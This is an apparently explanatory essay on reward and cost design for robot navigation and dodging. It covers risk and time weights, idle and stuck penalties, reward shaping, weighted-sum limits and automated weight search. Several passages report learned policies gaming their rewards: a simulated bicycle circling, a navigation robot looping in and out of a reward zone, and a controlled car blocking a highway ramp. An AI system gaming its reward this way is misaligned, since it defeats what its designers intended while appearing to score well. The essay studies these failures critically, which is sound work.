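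Wellhausen and Hutter write that a cost based only on risk would have caused large detours for minor gains in safety. They don't report a test of this, but the arithmetic supports the claim. Without a time term, the planner would choose a route with a 2.9% chance of failure over one with a 3% chance, even if the safer route were ten times as long. With their weights, that 0.1-point difference counts for only 0.5% as much as the slowest move.

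They did compare their planner with an older one that took the shortest feasible path, by replaying sensor data from the final. The average predicted risk per move was 0.03 with the new planner and 0.08 with the old one. For the riskiest 5% of moves, the predicted risk was at least 0.16 with the new and at least 0.49 with the old.

A risk term can also leave out part of the harm. During the network's training, a move counted as successful if the robot reached its goal, even if it bumped into something on the way. Two comparison planners relied on the network without a separate collision check, and their planned paths touched an obstacle in 25% and 37% of cases, compared with 6% for *ArtPlanner*. Most of these contacts were slight, but the robot could still catch a leg or damage equipment.

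A risk weight also cannot help when the map is wrong. At an underground station platform, the robot's height map would have shown flat ground or a gentle slope where there was a sharp drop. The team had added a fixed safety margin around ground that was unsafe to step on, which kept the planned path away from the edge.

The trade-off is even more explicit in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), which trains a robot arm to reach a cube among boxes. Each step within 10 cm of an obstacle loses as many points as 2 cm of progress earns, so an arm that advances 3 cm per step still gains points inside the danger zone. But the objective has no step penalty, so if moving away from the cube loses as many points as moving closer earns, a detour earns the same total for progress and avoids the obstacle penalty. While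 the arm is still learning, the small penalty may lead it to cut through the danger zone, even though going around would score higher over the whole attempt.

### How much a dodge costs

When the hazard is moving, the robot compares the collision penalty with the effort of getting out of the way, and that effort grows quickly as time runs out.

Suppose a robot at rest has T seconds to shift sideways by x metres, and the control term charges for squared acceleration. The cheapest dodge accelerates hardest at the start and eases off steadily:

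$$a(t)=\frac{3x}{T^3}(T-t)\qquad\int_0^T a(t)^2\,dt=\frac{3x^2}{T^3}$$

Halving the warning time makes the dodge eight times as costly. If a collision is certain and has a penalty C, a robot with control weight w_e should dodge only when

$$T>\left(\frac{3w_e x^2}{C}\right)^{1/3}$$

For a half-metre dodge and a collision penalty of 10, the threshold warning time is 0.42 seconds when the control weight is 1, and 1.96 seconds when it is 100. With a weight of 100 and half a second of warning, the collision penalty would have to exceed 600 for moving to be the better choice.

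Whether the robot can dodge at these thresholds also depends on how fast it can accelerate. A robot that can accelerate at 2 m/s² needs at least 0.71 seconds to move half a metre. With less warning, it is in an inevitable collision state, where no command can prevent the impact. At a control weight of 1, the robot's motors are the limit, because a dodge in 0.42 seconds would require an initial acceleration of 8.4 m/s². At a weight of 100, a robot with between 0.71 and 1.96 seconds of warning could get clear, but it scores higher on the objective by letting itself be hit.

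Smoothness terms penalise late dodges even more heavily. If the objective penalises the squared rate of change of acceleration, and the robot starts with zero acceleration, the minimum penalty for dodging a distance x within a warning time T is 20x²/T⁵. Halving the warning time multiplies this penalty by 32. The table shows these penalties for a half-metre dodge, which can be compared with a collision penalty of 10.

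| Warning | Effort, weight 1 | Effort, weight 100 | Smoothness, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.09 | 9.4 | 0.16 |
| 1 s | 0.75 | 75 | 5 |
| 0.5 s | 6 | 600 | 160 |
| 0.25 s | 48 | 4,800 | 5,120 |

A smoothness weight of 1 is enough by itself to stop the robot from dodging when it has less than 0.87 seconds of warning. The same weight has little effect when the robot has two seconds of warning, so a team that tunes it for comfortable everyday driving may not notice the problem until something approaches quickly.

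### Why the robot may wait until it is too late

A real robot is rarely certain that something will hit it. If the chance of a collision is 10%, the expected penalty falls from 10 to 1, and the thresholds above rise to 0.91 and 4.2 seconds.

As the object gets closer, the forecast usually becomes clearer, but the penalty for dodging grows. At a control weight of 100, dodging with 2.5 seconds of warning adds a penalty of 4.8, so it scores better than waiting only if the chance of a collision is above 48%. With 1.5 seconds left, the dodging penalty is 22, which is more than the penalty for a certain collision. If the robot's estimate of the collision chance first passes 48% during the last two seconds, dodging may never score better than waiting.

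A short planning horizon has a similar effect. A planner that plans only one second ahead can't account for the collision until one second before impact, even if the robot's sensors detected the vehicle much earlier. At a control weight of 100, that planner never dodges, although one with a three-second horizon and the same weights would.

Discounting also favours waiting, because most of the effort comes immediately and the collision comes later. In the dodge that takes the least effort, 87.5% of the effort falls in the first half of the available time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps per second, a penalty of 10 for a collision two seconds away is discounted to 3.7. With this discounting, the robot with a control weight of 100 no longer dodges, even with two seconds of warning.

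### Is a stationary robot to blame?

Some safety rules require only that a robot be at rest by the time anything hits it. Roboticists call this passive safety. It is a reasonable standard for a robot with limited sensors, which can usually guarantee that it will stop but not that nobody will run into it. Pedestrians can also walk around a stationary robot more easily than one that darts aside.

This rule about blame causes failures when it determines the collision penalty. If a stationary robot loses nothing when something hits it, C is zero in the inequality above, and no dodge is worth the effort, however much warning the robot gets. Dodging can even score worse than staying still. With a penalty of 10 points for a collision while moving, a dodge with a 1% chance of bumping into something loses the robot 0.1 points on average, while waiting for a reversing lorry to hit it loses none.

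Milder versions of the rule have a weaker effect, such as the LeTS-Drive collision penalty that Knox and colleagues audited, which is 1,500 at 1 m/s and 500 at rest. Slowing down before an impact is usually right because it reduces the damage. But if the other vehicle causes the impact, the damage also depends on that vehicle's speed, and the penalty doesn't. A penalty based on the relative speed of the two would still reward braking before hitting a wall, and would also give the robot a reason to get out of a lorry's way.

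### What robots trained to dodge show

Several recent projects have trained legged robots to dodge. In *REBot*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to escape approaching objects by jumping away or crouching. They compared it in simulation with a system for fast walking among static obstacles and with a method from drone research.

| Warning | REBot | Walking system | Drone method |
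|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.5 s | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5–1.5 s | 65% | 11% | 9% |
| 1.5–4.0 s | 81% | 51% | 41% |

On the real robot, REBot avoided 56% of the balls, sticks and kicks aimed at it. The dodge formula predicts the steep drop below half a second, but limited motor power would also produce it. The middle row is more informative because the same simulated robot could often escape in that time, but with the two comparison methods it mostly didn't. Xu and colleagues report that those methods kept using slow gaits.

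REBot's objective includes charges for energy and abrupt commands, but it also sets a target speed that rises as the warning time shrinks. This gives the robot more reason to move quickly just as moving becomes more expensive. Removing this term together with two others, for varied movements and escape direction, lowered success in the middle group from 65% to 59%. Skipping the first stage of training, with obstacles that appear suddenly but don't move, lowered it further, to 48%. (The paper's text describes this drop as 5%, but its table shows 17 percentage points.)

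In *Humanoid Dodgeball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train humanoid robots with an objective that changes when something approaches. With no threat, the robot earns up to 10 points per step for keeping its body still. Moving at 1 m/s would lose it almost all of those points, so during a threat the team replaces this reward, and others that favour a normal standing pose, with rewards for escaping.

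To measure the threat, the software predicts up to three seconds ahead and calculates the acceleration each body part needs to get clear, 2δ/τ², where δ is the distance it must move and τ is the time left. It converts this acceleration into a threat level between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward for escaping. For a body part that must move half a metre, the level is 0.02 with two seconds left, 0.22 with one second and 0.98 with half a second. The reward rises as escape takes more effort, which helps offset that effort. By itself, this would do little to make the robot move early, when dodging is easiest, but a separate penalty for closeness discourages waiting too long.

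A heavy penalty for moving the wrong way could make a robot hesitate. Zhang and colleagues penalise movement in the wrong direction five times as heavily as they reward movement in the right one. If the robot has to choose between two opposite directions, this term favours moving only when the robot is more than 83% sure of its choice. The other escape rewards may outweigh this term, but a designer who copied it alone could get a robot that stands still when it is unsure which way to go.

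*Unleashing the Agility of Wheeled-Legged Robots for High-Dynamic Reflexive Obstacle Evasion* (2026) reports that the success rate falls sharply without an explicit reward for evasion. It also shows why designers keep some restrictions on movement. Without the terms that keep commands feasible, the robot sometimes avoided the obstacle but often received commands that its lower-level controller couldn't follow. In *BARE* (2026), a humanoid that adapts recorded evasive movements avoided 83% of objects when it had the longest warning. Retraining it without the locality reward reduced this to 72%.

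There is little direct evidence on how weights affect dodging. The reported comparisons for REBot, *BARE* and the wheeled-legged robot remove whole rewards, training stages or parts of the controller. They show that a robot needs an incentive to move, but not how large a control or smoothness weight has to be before it stops dodging. A direct test would be to train the same robot with several control weights and, for each weight, record the shortest warning at which the robot still moves and the shortest warning at which its motors could have moved it clear.

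## Do rewards for moving and penalties for idling cure the problem?

When a robot stops too often, designers often add a penalty for waiting or a reward for moving. This can work if the robot stops because stopping scores best. It doesn't help a robot that lacks the skill or information to continue, and most of these terms create a new way to score well without reaching the goal.

### What each term changes

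In the table, as before, a trip takes T steps, the episode times out after H steps, and a collision has a penalty of C.

| Added term | Effect on waiting | Effect on a completed trip | What the robot may do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty c | −cH | −cT | crash early to stop the penalties |
| Idle penalty i | −iH | none, unless it has to pause | creep just above the speed limit for "idle" |
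| Time-out penalty B | −B at the end | none | crash before time runs out |
| Stuck penalty B, which ends the episode | −B at once | none, unless it has to pause | keep moving without getting anywhere |
| Progress reward worth D over the trip | none | +D | collect part of D, then crash |
| Speed bonus m per step | none | +mT | keep moving fast without arriving |

An idle penalty is better targeted than a step penalty because it doesn't lower the score for travelling. If T is 50 and H is 200, a step penalty of 0.01 improves the trip's score relative to waiting by 1.5 points, while an idle penalty of the same size improves it by 2.

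Like the step penalty, idle and time-out penalties make a deliberate crash more attractive. If the nearest obstacle is k steps away, the earlier condition for waiting to beat crashing becomes

$$C>(c+i)H+B-ck$$

Designers have to add a point to the collision penalty for every point the robot loses by waiting. Otherwise, crashing may become the way to end the episode with the smallest penalty.

Discounting weakens time-out penalties in particular, because they come only at the end of the episode.

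### An idle penalty for cars

*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving simulator whose objective subtracts 0.05 points for every step a car spends below 1 m/s, to discourage it from learning to stop and wait. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps, or 50 seconds, so a car that never moves can lose 75 points. Reaching the goal earns 45, and hitting another vehicle loses 6.

The idle penalty applies equally to a car that has frozen and one that is giving way. Without discounting, giving way for four seconds loses as many points as hitting the other car. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, even an endless wait loses at most 5 points, far less than the undiscounted total of 75.

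Another reward term can outweigh the idle penalty. The car earns up to 0.08 points per step for being centred in its lane and pointing the right way, even when it is stopped. A car stopped in that position therefore gains up to 0.03 points per step after the idle penalty. Over the whole episode that adds up to as much as 45 points, the same as the reward for reaching the goal, if no nearby car or road edge triggers another penalty.

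Each metre of progress along the route earns 2 points, so a car that can drive still scores better by driving than by parking. But three metres of progress also make up for the penalty for a collision. On a 100-metre route, a car that crashes halfway scores about 94 before the smaller terms, while a parked car scores at most 45. This objective therefore fails the parked-car test that Knox and colleagues applied to older driving rewards.

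The trained policy reached 80.1% of its goals in new road layouts, and 4.6% of cars collided. The test let cars continue after a collision, so some of the successful cars may also have collided. The main experiments compare vehicle physics and road friction, not reward terms, so they don't show what the idle penalty contributed.

### Ending the episode when the robot stops

A penalty for getting stuck is harsher because it ends the attempt. Yin, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-Based Geometry Estimation*, trained a four-legged robot to carry boards and tubes between obstacles. The robot loses 50 points if its forward and turning speeds both fall below set thresholds in a single step. It loses 40 for running out of time and only 10 for hitting something with its body, and it earns 400 for reaching the goal.

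With these weights, standing still scores lower than even a failed attempt to reach the goal. But a robot that sees no way through scores higher by bumping into an obstacle than by stopping. The robot loses 30 points for each step its load touches something, so ending the episode with a body collision can lose fewer points than letting the load scrape for one more step.

The rule also makes no exception for useful pauses. That may not matter among the fixed obstacles used in training, but it would be a problem for a robot that has to stop to let people pass.

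Turning on the spot avoids the stuck penalty, because the rule requires both speeds to be low. A spinning robot loses 0.5 points per step and then 40 at the time-out. Without discounting, this is worse than the stuck penalty after 20 steps. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the total loss is

$$50(1-0.99^H)+40\times0.99^H=50-10\times0.99^H$$

This is always less than 50, so spinning scores slightly better than stopping however long the episode lasts.

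Driving in circles scores better still. The objective gives 3 points for each step in which the robot moves straight ahead, whatever direction the goal is in, which leaves 2.5 after the step penalty. The reward for moving towards the goal roughly cancels over a full circle. With discounting, endless circling is worth at most 250 points, so a robot that is confident of reaching the goal should still go. But if only one risky gap remains, circling scores higher when the chance of getting through is below about 63%. (This assumes a long time limit and ignores the small reward for the last few metres.)

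Yin and colleagues don't report any circling, and their high success rates suggest it was uncommon. When given the load's dimensions, the robot reached its goal in 98.3% of real-world trials. They tested removing the training curriculum and parts of the load estimator, but didn't test removing the stuck penalty.

### Rewarding speed to overcome timidity

Some robots stop because most of their reward doesn't depend on moving. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small humanoid to follow speed commands over stepping stones and narrow beams. Policies trained from scratch tended to stop in front of these obstacles to avoid falling.

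At each step, the robot earns up to 2 points for matching the commanded speed, 2 for matching the commanded turning rate and 1.1 for staying upright. If the command is to walk straight ahead, a robot that stands still earns full points for turning rate and staying upright, or 3.1 of the available 5.1, with little risk of falling.

The team added a bonus of 1.5 points, which the robot earns whenever its forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. The wide range lets the robot slow down for a difficult step without losing the bonus.

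Suppose the commanded speed is 1 m/s and the speed reward falls off with a width of 0.5 m/s (the paper doesn't give the width). A robot that crosses carefully at half speed earns about 3.8 points per step without the bonus and 5.3 with it. If a fall near the start forfeits all later reward, crossing has a higher expected reward than standing still when the chance of falling is below about 18% without the bonus, or about 41% with it. The bonus therefore encourages the robot to practise crossings it would otherwise avoid.

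The robot gets the full bonus even at 30% of the commanded speed, so the bonus alone would let it move slowly on easy ground. The ordinary speed reward discourages this. Chen and colleagues say the robot stayed timid without the bonus, but they give no figures for that comparison.

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on how large a speed bonus should be. It describes a four-legged robot trained to run between obstacles, with a penalty of 100 for collisions. The robot earns 10 points per step for being within half a metre of the goal, and up to 10 for running fast while facing roughly towards it. Running earns the full 10 only at 4.5 m/s, which the robot can't reach. Circling the goal at 3.1 m/s earns 6.9 points per step, so the robot scores more by going to the goal than by continuing to run around it.

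The team halved and doubled this bonus for two learners. One uses a fixed collision penalty, and the other adjusts its penalty during training to try to keep collisions within a limit.

| Learner | Speed bonus | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | halved | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| Fixed penalty | normal | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% |
| Fixed penalty | doubled | 73.3% | 26.1% | 0.6% |
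| Adjusted penalty | halved | 49.1% | 7.4% | 43.5% |
| Adjusted penalty | normal | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% |
| Adjusted penalty | doubled | 82.5% | 10.9% | 6.6% |

With a larger bonus, the more cautious learner's time-outs fell from 43.5% to 6.6%, while its collisions rose by only 3.5 percentage points. The bolder learner rarely ran out of time anyway, so a larger bonus mainly caused more collisions. A designer should check whether a robot is failing through time-outs or collisions before rewarding it for moving faster. The figures are averages over three training runs, and the adjusted-penalty runs varied widely at the normal setting.

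The same objective has a stall penalty with a weight of 20, but it applies only when the robot is motionless, more than 2 metres from the goal and facing at least 105 degrees away from it. A robot that freezes while facing the goal avoids this penalty, though it misses the speed bonus and the rewards for arriving.

The narrow rule may still help at the start of an episode. The robot starts out facing a random direction, so in roughly 40% of episodes it has to turn before it can earn the speed bonus. Neither Rudin and colleagues, who used a broader stalling penalty, nor He and colleagues report a run without the term.

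### When the robot doesn't know how to continue

Rewarding a robot for moving can't give it information that it lacks. The load-carrying experiments compared policies trained with the same rewards and stuck penalty but different information. In a simulated warehouse, the policy that received the load's dimensions reached its goal in 91.7% of trials. The policy without them reached its goal in 63.3%, and in only 45% when it carried a board sideways.

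Missing skills cause a similar problem. The parkour robot learned to walk and to climb separately, then needed further training to switch between them. Without that training, it often walked into a wall or stepped on the spot in front of an obstacle. It succeeded in 33% of trials, compared with 98% after learning to switch.

He and colleagues also found that dense obstacles could trap their robot in a dead end, which caused some of its time-outs. They suggest giving the robot memory or a hint about the wider route. A larger idle penalty would lower the score for staying in the dead end but would give the robot no information about how to leave.

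### Loops that earn reward

A robot can exploit a reward for movement by repeating the rewarded part of a journey. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalize riding away from it, so the bicycle learned to ride in circles near the start, earning reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) reported a more subtle version of the problem in *OVRL-v2*, where they trained a robot to find places shown in photographs. They began with an existing reward that encouraged the robot to face the goal, but only within a set distance of it. The robot learned to enter this area, turn towards the goal, leave, turn back and repeat, without ever ending the episode. Leaving did not take back the reward it had earned inside, so each visit could earn more.

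The objective also had a step penalty, but it was evidently too small to outweigh the reward from the loop. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the problem because it appears only in large enough training runs. If so, a small trial run can't rule out such a loop.

Rewarding speed across a group can also make one vehicle block the others. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained a policy to control some of the cars in simulated traffic merging onto a highway. The aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Larger neural networks learned to block the ramp with a stationary controlled car, which kept the highway traffic fast.

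An objective that rewards the average speed of all cars can score higher when some cars wait on the ramp and never arrive. If 18 cars travel at 30 m/s while two wait on the ramp, the average speed is 27 m/s. If letting those two merge slows all 20 cars to 25 m/s, the average falls to 25 m/s. A speed bonus for the controlled car alone would remove this incentive, but it would also reward that car for pushing into traffic.

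### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without making loops profitable. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a path of n steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted bonuses add up to

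$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and the robot starts 5 metres away. Without discounting, moving a metre closer and then back earns nothing, as with the progress reward in *OASIS*. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first move earns 1.04 and the second loses 0.95, or 0.94 after discounting, for a net gain of about 0.1. But a robot that stands still for two steps gains exactly the same amount, so going back and forth has no advantage.

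Yadav and colleagues used this idea to fix their turning reward. They set the angle to the goal at 180 degrees whenever the robot is outside the area, and use the true angle inside it. The robot earns reward when this value decreases and loses reward when it increases.

If it enters facing 60 degrees away from the goal, it gains credit for 120 degrees. Turning to face the goal earns credit for the other 60, and leaving the area takes back all 180. (Their formula omits the discount factor, so the cancellation is exact only without discounting.)

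With the same neural network, the new reward raised a score that combines success with path efficiency from 27.9% to 33.5%. The success rate barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.9%, so the gain came from more direct routes.

### Why shaping alone can't make a robot set off

The theorem guarantees that potential-based bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. They therefore add no new exploits to a good objective, but if standing still scores best under a bad objective, it will still score best with the bonuses. The bonuses may still help a robot discover a journey that already scores better than waiting.

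For the earlier robot, with a goal reward of 1, a step penalty of 0.01, a collision penalty of 60 and a 5% chance of crashing, going scores −2.55 and waiting scores −2. A designer could add a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, which starts 10 metres away, without discounting. When episodes can end early, the theorem holds only if the potential is set to zero at every ending, including crashes and time-outs. Both options then gain 10 points. Going scores 7.45 and waiting scores 8, so waiting is still best.

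Many navigation objectives reward each metre of progress without making this adjustment at the end. With one point per metre, waiting still scores −2, but the score for going rises to 7.2 if crashes happen halfway on average. Setting off now scores higher than waiting because the progress reward has changed the objective, rather than just guiding the robot towards it.

That change also rewards incomplete trips, as did the driving objectives that failed the parked-car test. If the collision penalty were 1 instead of 60, driving halfway and crashing would score 3.75, compared with −2 for waiting.

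## Can the right weights always be found by tuning?

When extra terms don't fix an objective, a team can go back to adjusting the weights, which often produces a working robot. But there are some sensible behaviours that no set of weights will select, and weights that suit one building or learning algorithm may fail with another.

### A route that no weight selects

Suppose a robot can take three routes, and its objective adds the time to w times the risk. The lowest total wins.

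| Route | Time | Risk | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| B | 16 | 6 | 19 | 22 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

No weight selects B, even though it is a reasonable compromise and none of the routes is worse than another on both counts. B beats A only when w is above 1.5, and it beats C only when w is below 0.67. As w rises, the robot switches directly from A to C at w = 1.

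A team tuning this robot would see it take the riskiest route at a weight of 0.99 and the slowest at 1.01. Trying more weights in between wouldn't help. Near the jump, small errors in estimated risk can also change the route. At a weight of 1, a planner whose estimate of A's risk drifts between 9.9 and 10.1 will keep switching between the two routes while both are open.

On a graph of risk against time, the straight line from A to C passes through a risk of 4 at a time of 16. B has the same time but a risk of 6, so it lies on the worse side of that line. Points with equal weighted sums form a straight line, and the weight sets only the slope of that line. At any weight, therefore, A or C has a lower total than B. If B's risk were 3, any weight between about 0.86 and 1.33 would select it.

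The three routes form a Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) use geometry to explain why weighted sums reach every part of a front only when it is convex, which here means that it bulges towards low time and low risk. They describe this limitation as already well known. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) raised the same problem for learned policies and argued that learning systems should produce a set of trade-offs.

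### Choosing a route at random

A robot that took A on 60% of its trips and C on the other 40% would average a time of 14 and a risk of 6. That is the same risk as B in less time, but no single trip would have that time and risk.

Whether the mixture is better than B depends on what the numbers represent. If risk is the percentage chance of a collision, a fleet manager who cares only about total collisions and total hours should prefer the mixture. If deliveries have a deadline of 18, the mixture misses it on 40% of trips, while B always meets it. If risk is a radiation dose and anything above 8 damages the robot, the mixture damages it on 60% of trips.

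Some recent papers treat such mixtures as a solution to the geometric limit. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that in discounted problems, the averages achievable by policies that depend only on the current state form a convex set, so each point on the front can be recovered with some choice of weights. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) acknowledges the usual objection to weighted sums but relies on a similar result to justify using one.

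The result concerns averages and is of limited use for tuning. The 60/40 mixture is optimal only at a weight of exactly 1, where A, C and every mixture of the two score 20. Because of this tie, an ordinary learning algorithm could just as well settle on A every time as on the 60/40 mixture. A planner that always returns a single best path doesn't produce a mixture.

### Scores that aren't sums

B can win under a different formula, Chebyshev scoring. It measures how far each route falls short of the best available time (10) and the best available risk (0), multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and uses the larger result as the route's score. With both weights set to 1, A and C score 10 and B scores 6, so B wins with the lowest score. If the time weight stays at 1, B still wins for any risk weight between 0.6 and 1.67.

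This is easy for a planner that compares complete paths but awkward for a learner. Suppose the first half of a trip has a time shortfall of 6 and no risk, and the second half has a risk shortfall of 6 and no lost time. Each half scores 6, and so does the whole trip, even though the halves sum to 12. The robot therefore can't judge its next step without knowing how much time and risk it has already used up. Standard learning algorithms assume that the rewards of individual steps add up. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) warn in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that rewriting the problem to make rewards additive again can create too many states to solve.

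Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared the approaches on a grid where a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures are further away, and the submarine loses a point with each step, which gives ten best trade-offs between treasure and time. They trained agents with 11 weightings of the two, for 400,000 steps each, and repeated everything ten times.

The weighted sum found only the nearest and furthest treasures. After discounting, the nearest is worth 1 with a step penalty of 1, and the furthest is worth 18.61 with a penalty of 8.64. A treasure between them is worth 13.71 with a penalty of 8.33. A straight line between the two extremes gives about 17.9 at that penalty, so this treasure falls below the line, like route B. By the same figures, a treasure weight of up to 0.3 gives the nearest treasure the higher score and a weight of 0.4 or more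 gives it to the furthest, so most of the 11 training runs were redundant.

Chebyshev scoring found three of the ten trade-offs. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of trade-offs for each action instead of one score, found nine.

But Chebyshev scoring isn't always better than the weighted sum. In a larger grid with three kinds of object to collect, the weighted sum found 12 trade-offs from 64 weightings and Chebyshev found 9. (The paper's text gives 14 and 11.) Pareto Q-learning couldn't run there because it stores a table entry for every state and action. A real robot has far more states and actions than this grid.

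Roijers and colleagues argue on practical grounds for producing several policies and letting people choose, because weighing hypothetical trade-offs in advance can be much harder than picking from actual alternatives. A designer shown routes A, B and C might choose B at once without being able to name a weight. But if B isn't best under any weighted sum, the designer will never see it if the method discards all such policies.

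### Why good weights stop being good

Even where suitable weights exist, changing one can make another unsuitable. Suppose route C has many turns, with a smoothness penalty of 5, while A has none. The robot now switches from A to C at a risk weight of 1 + 0.5w_s, where w_s is the smoothness weight. With a risk weight of 1.5 and no smoothness term, it takes C, the safe route. If the team later sets the smoothness weight to 2 for a gentler ride, the switching point rises to 2 and the robot goes back to A, the dangerous route.

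The sizes of the terms also vary from place to place. If an objective adds one barrier penalty for each nearby person, its barrier term is five times as large among ten people as among two at the same distances. A weight that keeps the robot a comfortable distance from people in a quiet corridor may make it freeze in a busy one. Similarly, the smallest weight that makes the robot go around a hazard depends on the length of the detour.

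The learning algorithm also matters. The trial-and-error study by Booth and colleagues included computer experiments on its food-and-water task. They gave each of the four situations (hungry or not, thirsty or not) one of nine values. Removing combinations that obviously favoured drinking forever left 5,196 reward functions. They then trained ten agents with each one and ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent fed during training.

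The rankings of rewards under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, two rewards picked at random would be in the same order in both rankings about 53.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Changing how strongly each new experience altered the agent's estimates gave a correlation of 0.11 between rankings.

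Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because each score averages only ten runs. But Booth and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with the largest differences 1,000 times, and the differences remained. With one reward and a discount factor of 0.8, agents were fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps, compared with about 12,600 at a discount factor of 0.99.

They also used four learning algorithms to test 107 rewards that their participants had written. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward gave 232,055 fed steps with one algorithm and 107 with another, although the gap narrowed in a longer rerun.

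The participants ran into the same problem without noticing. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant chose a reward that averaged 1,031 fed steps with a standard algorithm over one that averaged 138,092. The final choice may still have suited the participant's own set-up, which would make the mistake hard to spot.

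This is one small grid task, and a robot's weights may be more sensitive or less so. Still, a team that changes its learning algorithm or discount factor should expect to tune its weights again.

### Letting a program search

Hand-tuning covers few combinations of weights. The participants above tried about four rewards each, but an objective with six weights has five free ratios, and ten values for each ratio would make 100,000 combinations.

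*Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) automated the search for reward weights for a wheeled robot that steers by lidar. The program tried random weights in its first 100 trials, then used the results of completed trials to choose later weights. Each trial took about 12 hours and trained a policy for 5 million steps on a simulated floor of 23 by 18 metres. For trips to a single goal, the program kept the weights whose policy arrived most often, and for following a path, those whose policy reached the largest share of waypoints. It then fixed the reward and searched for the best neural network sizes.

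Training 1,000 policies took 12 days, with 100 running at a time. At that speed, trying all 100,000 combinations would take more than three years.

| Task | Training measure: hand-tuned / searched | Success in new buildings: hand-tuned / searched |
|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.54 / 0.90 | 86.5% / 89% |
| Path following | 0.26 / 0.56 | 88.3% / 98.7% |

The paper's headline gains of 23% and 26% are over planners that don't learn. Compared with hand-tuned learned policies, the gain in new buildings was 10.4 percentage points for path following and only 2.5 for single goals, far less than the training measure suggests. The tests allowed more time per trip than training did, which may have narrowed the gap by helping the slower hand-tuned robot. That robot twirled between forward and reverse, although its lidar couldn't see behind it, while the policies from the search drove smoothly forwards.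 The search probably improved the driving as well as the number of arrivals, but the second stage also changed the networks, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the weights.

The weights are strange. The program set the collision penalty to 34.2 for path following and 0.12 for single goals, a 285-fold difference for the same robot. In the single-goal objective, the robot gains 0.671 points per step for each metre it is from the nearest obstacle, twice what it loses for each metre it is from the goal.

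In a large open hall, this objective rewards standing still more than reaching the goal. A robot parked 5 metres from its goal and 5 metres from the nearest obstacle gains about 1.2 points per step, or 622 over a 100-second episode. Driving straight to the goal at top speed earns about 68, including the bonus of 16 for arriving. These totals ignore discounting and assume that arrival ends the episode. The trained robot evidently didn't stand still, since it reached 89% of its goals in three large buildings. The program had found weights with which one algorithm learned to reach goals on one floor. Those weights would be a poor guide to what the robot should be rewarded for, and further training in an open hall might teach the robot to stand still.

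Booth and colleagues argue that fixing the reward first and changing the network afterwards may miss the best combination, because the best reward depends on the rest of the learning set-up. Chiang and colleagues split the search this way because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings.

### When a language model writes the reward

Tuning weights can't add a term the designers left out. Eureka, the 2023 method mentioned earlier, instead has a language model write the whole reward as code. It trains policies with several candidate rewards, scores the policies on a separate measure of the task, and gives the results back to the model so it can write better rewards.

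This gets around the geometric limit in principle, because code can contain more than a weighted sum. For example, a reward could select route B if it penalized time lightly but added heavy penalties for risk above 6 on a single trip and for time above 18. But the search will keep such a reward only if its outer measure, the score it uses to compare the trained policies, also ranks B highest. If the outer measure just added time and risk, the search would return to rewards that select A or C.

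The outer measure also has to detect bad code, such as the Eureka rewards mentioned earlier that let a robot score highly while failing the task. Such a reward does little harm if the search rejects it, but whether it does depends entirely on how the search measures success.

### Can the outer measure be satisfied by stopping?

| Outer measure | Score for a robot that never moves | Other weakness |
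|---|---|---|
| Share of trips completed | 0%, the worst possible | treats a crash and a safe stop alike |
| Share of waypoints reached | 0%, if none is at the start | gives nearly full marks for always stopping just short |
| Share of trips without a collision | 100%, if nothing hits it | ignores whether the robot arrives |
| Collisions per kilometre | undefined, though software may record it as 0 | favours long, easy routes |
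| Trips completed minus λ × collisions | 0 | can favour stopping, depending on λ |

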